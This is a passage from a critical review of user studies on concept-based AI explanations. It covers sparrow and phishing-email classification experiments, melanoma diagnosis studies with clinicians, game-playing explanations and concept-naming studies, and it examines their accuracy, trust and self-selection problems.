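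crested head + white throat + striped chest − warm-coloured eyebrow − warm-coloured chest − plain sides.

Each value was between −1 and 1, depending on how strongly the encoder detected the feature. The boxes did not show that strength, and the instructions warned users that the same boxes could lead to different answers. A click set the value to 1 or −1, so a user's correction counted for more than any detection by the encoder.

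The researchers chose conditions that favoured concepts. They removed senders' addresses from the emails because the model had no concept for them, although a suspicious address is strong evidence of fraud. They also used only photographs that showed all the relevant parts of the bird.

### What the concepts added

The table shows how often participants were right. The last column is partly calculated from the others, so its approximate figures could be off by four or five percentage points.

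| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Concepts editable | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

All three kinds of support were significantly better than none for emails, but only the two with concepts were significantly better for sparrows. Neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group in either task. The experiments therefore show that a model with concepts is better than no model, but give weaker evidence that the concepts themselves helped.

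The best evidence that seeing concepts helps people comes from emails the model misclassified. People who saw its concepts classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label (p = 0.047). When the model was right, both groups scored about 87%. The concepts seem to have helped people reject wrong labels without making them reject correct ones. People with no help from the model did about as well on the misclassified emails as those who saw concepts, so the concepts mainly offset the harm of seeing a wrong label.

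In the sparrow experiment, by contrast, seeing concepts raised accuracy when the model was right, but when it was wrong, people who saw them did no better than people who saw only the label, and apparently worse than people with no support. The concepts may simply have made the model more persuasive. None of the differences on misclassified photographs was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiments used only six misclassified emails and four misclassified photographs, so a single unusual item could have a large effect.

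Uneven exclusions complicate the sparrow comparison further. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 had no support, 38 saw only labels, 19 saw concepts and nine could edit them. Bogani and colleagues suggest that people without support missed the instructions hidden in the on-screen text because they were not used to reading it. After the first 400 participants, the researchers assigned new people to the groups that had lost the most, rather than at random. The results were the same for the first 400 alone, but analyzing them separately doesn't correct for the exclusions. If the checks removed careless people, the remaining no-support group was unusually careful, and the concepts may help more than it appears.

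### Who edited, and whether it helped

People were more likely to edit concepts the model had got wrong. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. The email concepts were harder to judge, and even two of the researchers agreed on only 74% of them, compared with 90% for the sparrows.

In both experiments, more than a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The others changed about half of the wrong sparrow concepts.

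Editing was associated with better decisions for the sparrows but not for the emails. People were right about 88% of the photographs on which they edited a concept and 79% of the others (p < 0.001). For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The sparrow difference was about as large among people who edited at least once, so it doesn't just reflect differences between people who edited and people who never did. But people chose when to edit, and may have done so on the photographs they had looked at most closely.

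Bogani and colleagues also recalculated the results without the people who never edited. In the sparrow experiment, excluding them raised the accuracy of the group with editable concepts from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). This is their main evidence that editing makes concepts more useful than a label alone.

The comparison has a self-selection problem. People who edit are probably more motivated, and the recalculation removes the least engaged people from one group but keeps similar people in the others. The results fit this explanation, since the sparrow participants who never edited must have scored roughly 77%, while the group with fixed concepts averaged 82% with the same information.

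Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement for emails. Their supplementary analysis weakens this argument. Relative to the no-support group, the exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer by about 36% for sparrows and 24% for emails, which is a similar pattern. Motivation may also matter more for sparrows, where people have to look closely at small features.

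Without the exclusion, the groups that could and couldn't edit the concepts were almost equally accurate in both experiments, so the evidence that editing them helps more than only seeing them is weak.

The paper recommends concept bottleneck models for tasks that people find difficult, where the concepts are easy to identify and users are willing to edit them. The advice is sensible, but the two tasks differ in both how difficult they are and how easy their concepts are to identify, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

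### Better decisions without shared reasoning

Better decisions are weak evidence that a person and a model share a task model. Suppose the model answers "Savannah" partly because it has wrongly detected a striped chest. Someone who sees that the chest is plain, and knows that stripes count in favour of "Savannah", has a reason to doubt the answer, however much weight they would give to stripes themselves.

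The instructions for both concept groups defined each feature, showed where on the bird to look for it, and identified the species it indicated. The other groups received only three example photographs of each species. Some of the concept groups' advantage may therefore come from being taught to tell the sparrows apart rather than from the model's predictions. If so, the concepts improved people's understanding of the task, which is useful but different from matching the understanding they already had.

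People can also benefit when a concept's name doesn't match what the network learned. Bogani and colleagues changed several names to make them clearer to participants. The encoder had learned "brown crown" and "buff nape" from the CUB labels, but participants saw boxes labelled "crested head" and "warm-coloured eyebrow". Someone who looked for a crest and corrected the box was overwriting a value that the encoder had learned from crown colour. The correction could still improve the answer, because the label predictor uses that value as evidence for "Savannah" whatever the concept is called.

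The concept predictions were often poor under their original names too. The sparrow encoder learned its concepts from the 198 other species in CUB, so it could not learn to recognise the two sparrow species themselves. Only 60% of the features it detected in test photographs of the two species matched the species-level labels, but the model still identified 81.4% of the birds correctly. The email model found only 7% of the requests to open an attachment, although it classified 92.3% of emails correctly.

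Like the blackjack and dermatology studies, these two experiments didn't ask people to predict the model's answers, so they don't show whether people understood the model. The edits show that many people compared the concepts with the photograph, but people could have made these edits without knowing how the answer would change, because the interface displayed the result.

### Confidence and trust

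Concepts did not affect people's confidence in the email task, where a quarter of all answers already had the highest confidence rating. In the sparrow task, median confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 was 4 for people who could edit concepts and 3 for people without support (p = 0.025). People without support said they were purely guessing on about one photograph in ten, almost three times as often as people who saw fixed concepts.

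Participants who had used a model also rated eight statements about their trust in it. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. When the researchers left out people who never edited, ratings of one statement differed in both experiments, with editors less inclined than label-only participants to agree that the system could do better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, editors' median ratings were 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 for label-only participants.

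Bogani and colleagues suggest that working with the concepts may have reduced people's trust in the model's abilities. Distrust may instead have led people to edit the concepts, since those who already doubted the model had more reason to do so. Lower trust may also have been appropriate, because the model got one in five items wrong and often detected the wrong features.

An exploratory analysis of people's behaviour, rather than their ratings, tested whether wrong concepts led them to reject the right answer. It covered only sparrow photographs that the model had identified correctly. Each additional wrong concept lowered people's odds of answering correctly by 28% when they couldn't edit the concepts, and raised those odds by 21% when they could. The difference between the two trends was just significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant alone, and no photograph had more than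 two wrong concepts. The result is plausible because someone who corrects a wrong concept and sees that the model's answer stays the same has a good reason to accept that answer.

### Dermatologists and their reasons

Trust rose much more clearly in a study with 116 clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). Its model looks for established signs in images of skin lesions, such as grey patterns or irregularly placed dark dots. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma signs, and a harmless mole otherwise. This fixed rule resembles a checklist that clinicians already use. To improve grounding, the researchers also trained the model's attribution maps to match regions that dermatologists had outlined.

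The clinicians first diagnosed images alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with an added explanation that gave the signs the model had found, their locations and its confidence. Their balanced accuracy, which counts melanomas and moles equally, was 66.2%, 72.3% and 73.2% in the three phases. Seeing the diagnosis improved accuracy significantly, but adding the explanation did not improve it significantly further (p = 0.34). Even with the explanation, their accuracy was well below the model's 81% on its test images.

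The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model's by 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the model slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 68%, although this increase could be due to chance. Explanations that make people trust a model more without clearly improving their decisions may do harm if people follow the model's mistakes.

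The study also recorded something that the sparrow and email experiments did not. In the first phase, before clinicians had any help from the model, they selected the signs that supported their own diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues compared these with the signs the model found, using the Sørensen-Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × shared signs / (signs chosen by the clinician + signs found by the model).

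If a clinician chooses three signs and the model finds two, with one in common, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average overlap between clinician and model was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two clinicians who judged the same image. When the clinician and the model both diagnosed melanoma, the average overlap was 0.46.

Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment. It seems fairer to say that clinicians gave quite different reasons from each other, and that the model's reasons differed from theirs about as much. The measure also captures only which signs each identified, so it would miss a clinician who listed the same two signs as the model but wanted a third before diagnosing melanoma.

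Shared reasons had only a small effect on trust. When a clinician and the model both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician tended to trust the model somewhat more if their reasons overlapped more (a correlation of 0.23). When both diagnosed a mole, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.1). The researchers attribute this to the label "melanoma simulator", which one annotator had given to most of the moles in the training data. The model learned to use it as a reason, and many clinicians did not accept it.

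Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a clearer benefit. 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with only the model's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The researchers suggest that the explanations helped more than in the earlier study because the model was more accurate, the participants had fewer other tasks, and the display included only the sign the model was most confident about.

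The dermatologists may have improved simply because they saw the same images twice, always with the explanation the second time. The researchers argue that doctors remember few of the medical images they see, but practice or a second look could still help. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. In the smaller part of the study, with 25 dermatologists and a dedicated eye tracker, the improvement was not significant (p = 0.31).

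The eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined the screen more when they disagreed with the model. With only a diagnosis, their eyes rested on an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7, so the explanations didn't stop them from looking closely at disputed cases. But eye movements can't show whether the dermatologists were checking the model's reasons or looking for their own.

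This model computed the diagnosis and the signs in two separate output layers, so it was not a strict concept bottleneck model. The sign on the screen could be correct and helpful without having contributed to the diagnosis. That may not matter to a dermatologist who uses the sign as a reminder of where to look, but it matters to someone who wants to know why the model predicted "melanoma".

Neither study let clinicians edit the signs. The dermatology study by Furby and colleagues let them edit concepts. But as Bogani and colleagues point out, it had no group without concepts or editing, so we can't separate the effects of concepts and editing from the effect of the diagnosis.

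### Experiments with games

Bogani and colleagues also criticise Furby's blackjack experiment for its small groups, its atypical task and its use of sliders for yes-or-no concepts. Saying that the dealer's card is 70% a ten makes little sense, so participants in Bogani and colleagues' own study could only switch concepts on or off.

They also object that the experiment had no condition without support. They overlook that each player played the first game without support, but a single game is a noisy baseline, and practice could explain any later improvement.

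In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) tested whether people learn from concepts in two other games, Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft gently. They explained the moves of AI agents to people. In Connect 4, for example, one explanation for choosing a column was that it "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". They required every concept to come from human knowledge of the game, relate to its goal and apply to many situations. In chess, the king's safety would count as a concept under these requirements, but the position of a single piece would not.

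Bogani and colleagues describe a user study in which people played unaided, then with support, then unaided again. Those who had received concept explanations improved more between the two unaided sessions. This is better evidence about how people understand the task than their accuracy with the model present, because they had to apply what they had learned on their own. However, the groups had only 15 people each, and nobody could edit the concepts.

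The experiment provides little evidence about whether people understood the agent. A separate model matched each move to an explanation that experts had written in advance. These explanations described why a move was good, not necessarily how the agent chose it. People may have learned to play better because the explanations were sound commentary on the game.

Editing may be most useful when the concepts describe the user. Furby and colleagues mention a document recommendation system whose accuracy improved by 20% to 47% when people edited its concepts. Users presumably know their own interests better than any model does, but a novice may well misjudge a bird's markings, such as a sparrow's eyebrow.

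### Naming and rating concepts

Many studies of concepts don't involve a decision at all. In some, people only say what a concept shows, which is a useful check when a model has learned its concepts without labels. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed people images with the region for one concept highlighted and asked them to choose phrases that described it, or "none of them" if they saw nothing consistent. For comparison, other participants saw regions that the researchers had marked by hand or scribbled at random.

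| Bird photographs | Found something to name | Pairs of answers that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by hand | 94.9% | 59.5% |
| Learned by the model | 87.4% | 53.0% |
| Random scribbles | 21.2% | 19.8% |

People could name most of the learned concepts, and they agreed on the names almost as often as they did for regions marked by hand. They found it harder to tell the concepts apart. The learned concepts scored 0.549 on a measure of how much the answers for different concepts overlapped, where lower is better. This was closer to the score for random scribbles (0.574) than to the score for hand-marked regions (0.512).

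The model may not respond to the named feature, such as the yellow of a "yellow head", even when the concept has a shared name. Wang and colleagues did not ask people to classify birds with these concepts, so their study can't show whether the names would help anyone decide.

In other studies, people rate how clear, informative or trustworthy an explanation is. Bogani and colleagues cite several in which concept explanations were rated highly, but note that most did not measure the accuracy of people's decisions. Ratings can reveal confusing concepts before anyone has to rely on them. They are a poor substitute for measuring decisions, since explanations in the 2024 melanoma study increased clinicians' trust in the model but hardly improved their accuracy.
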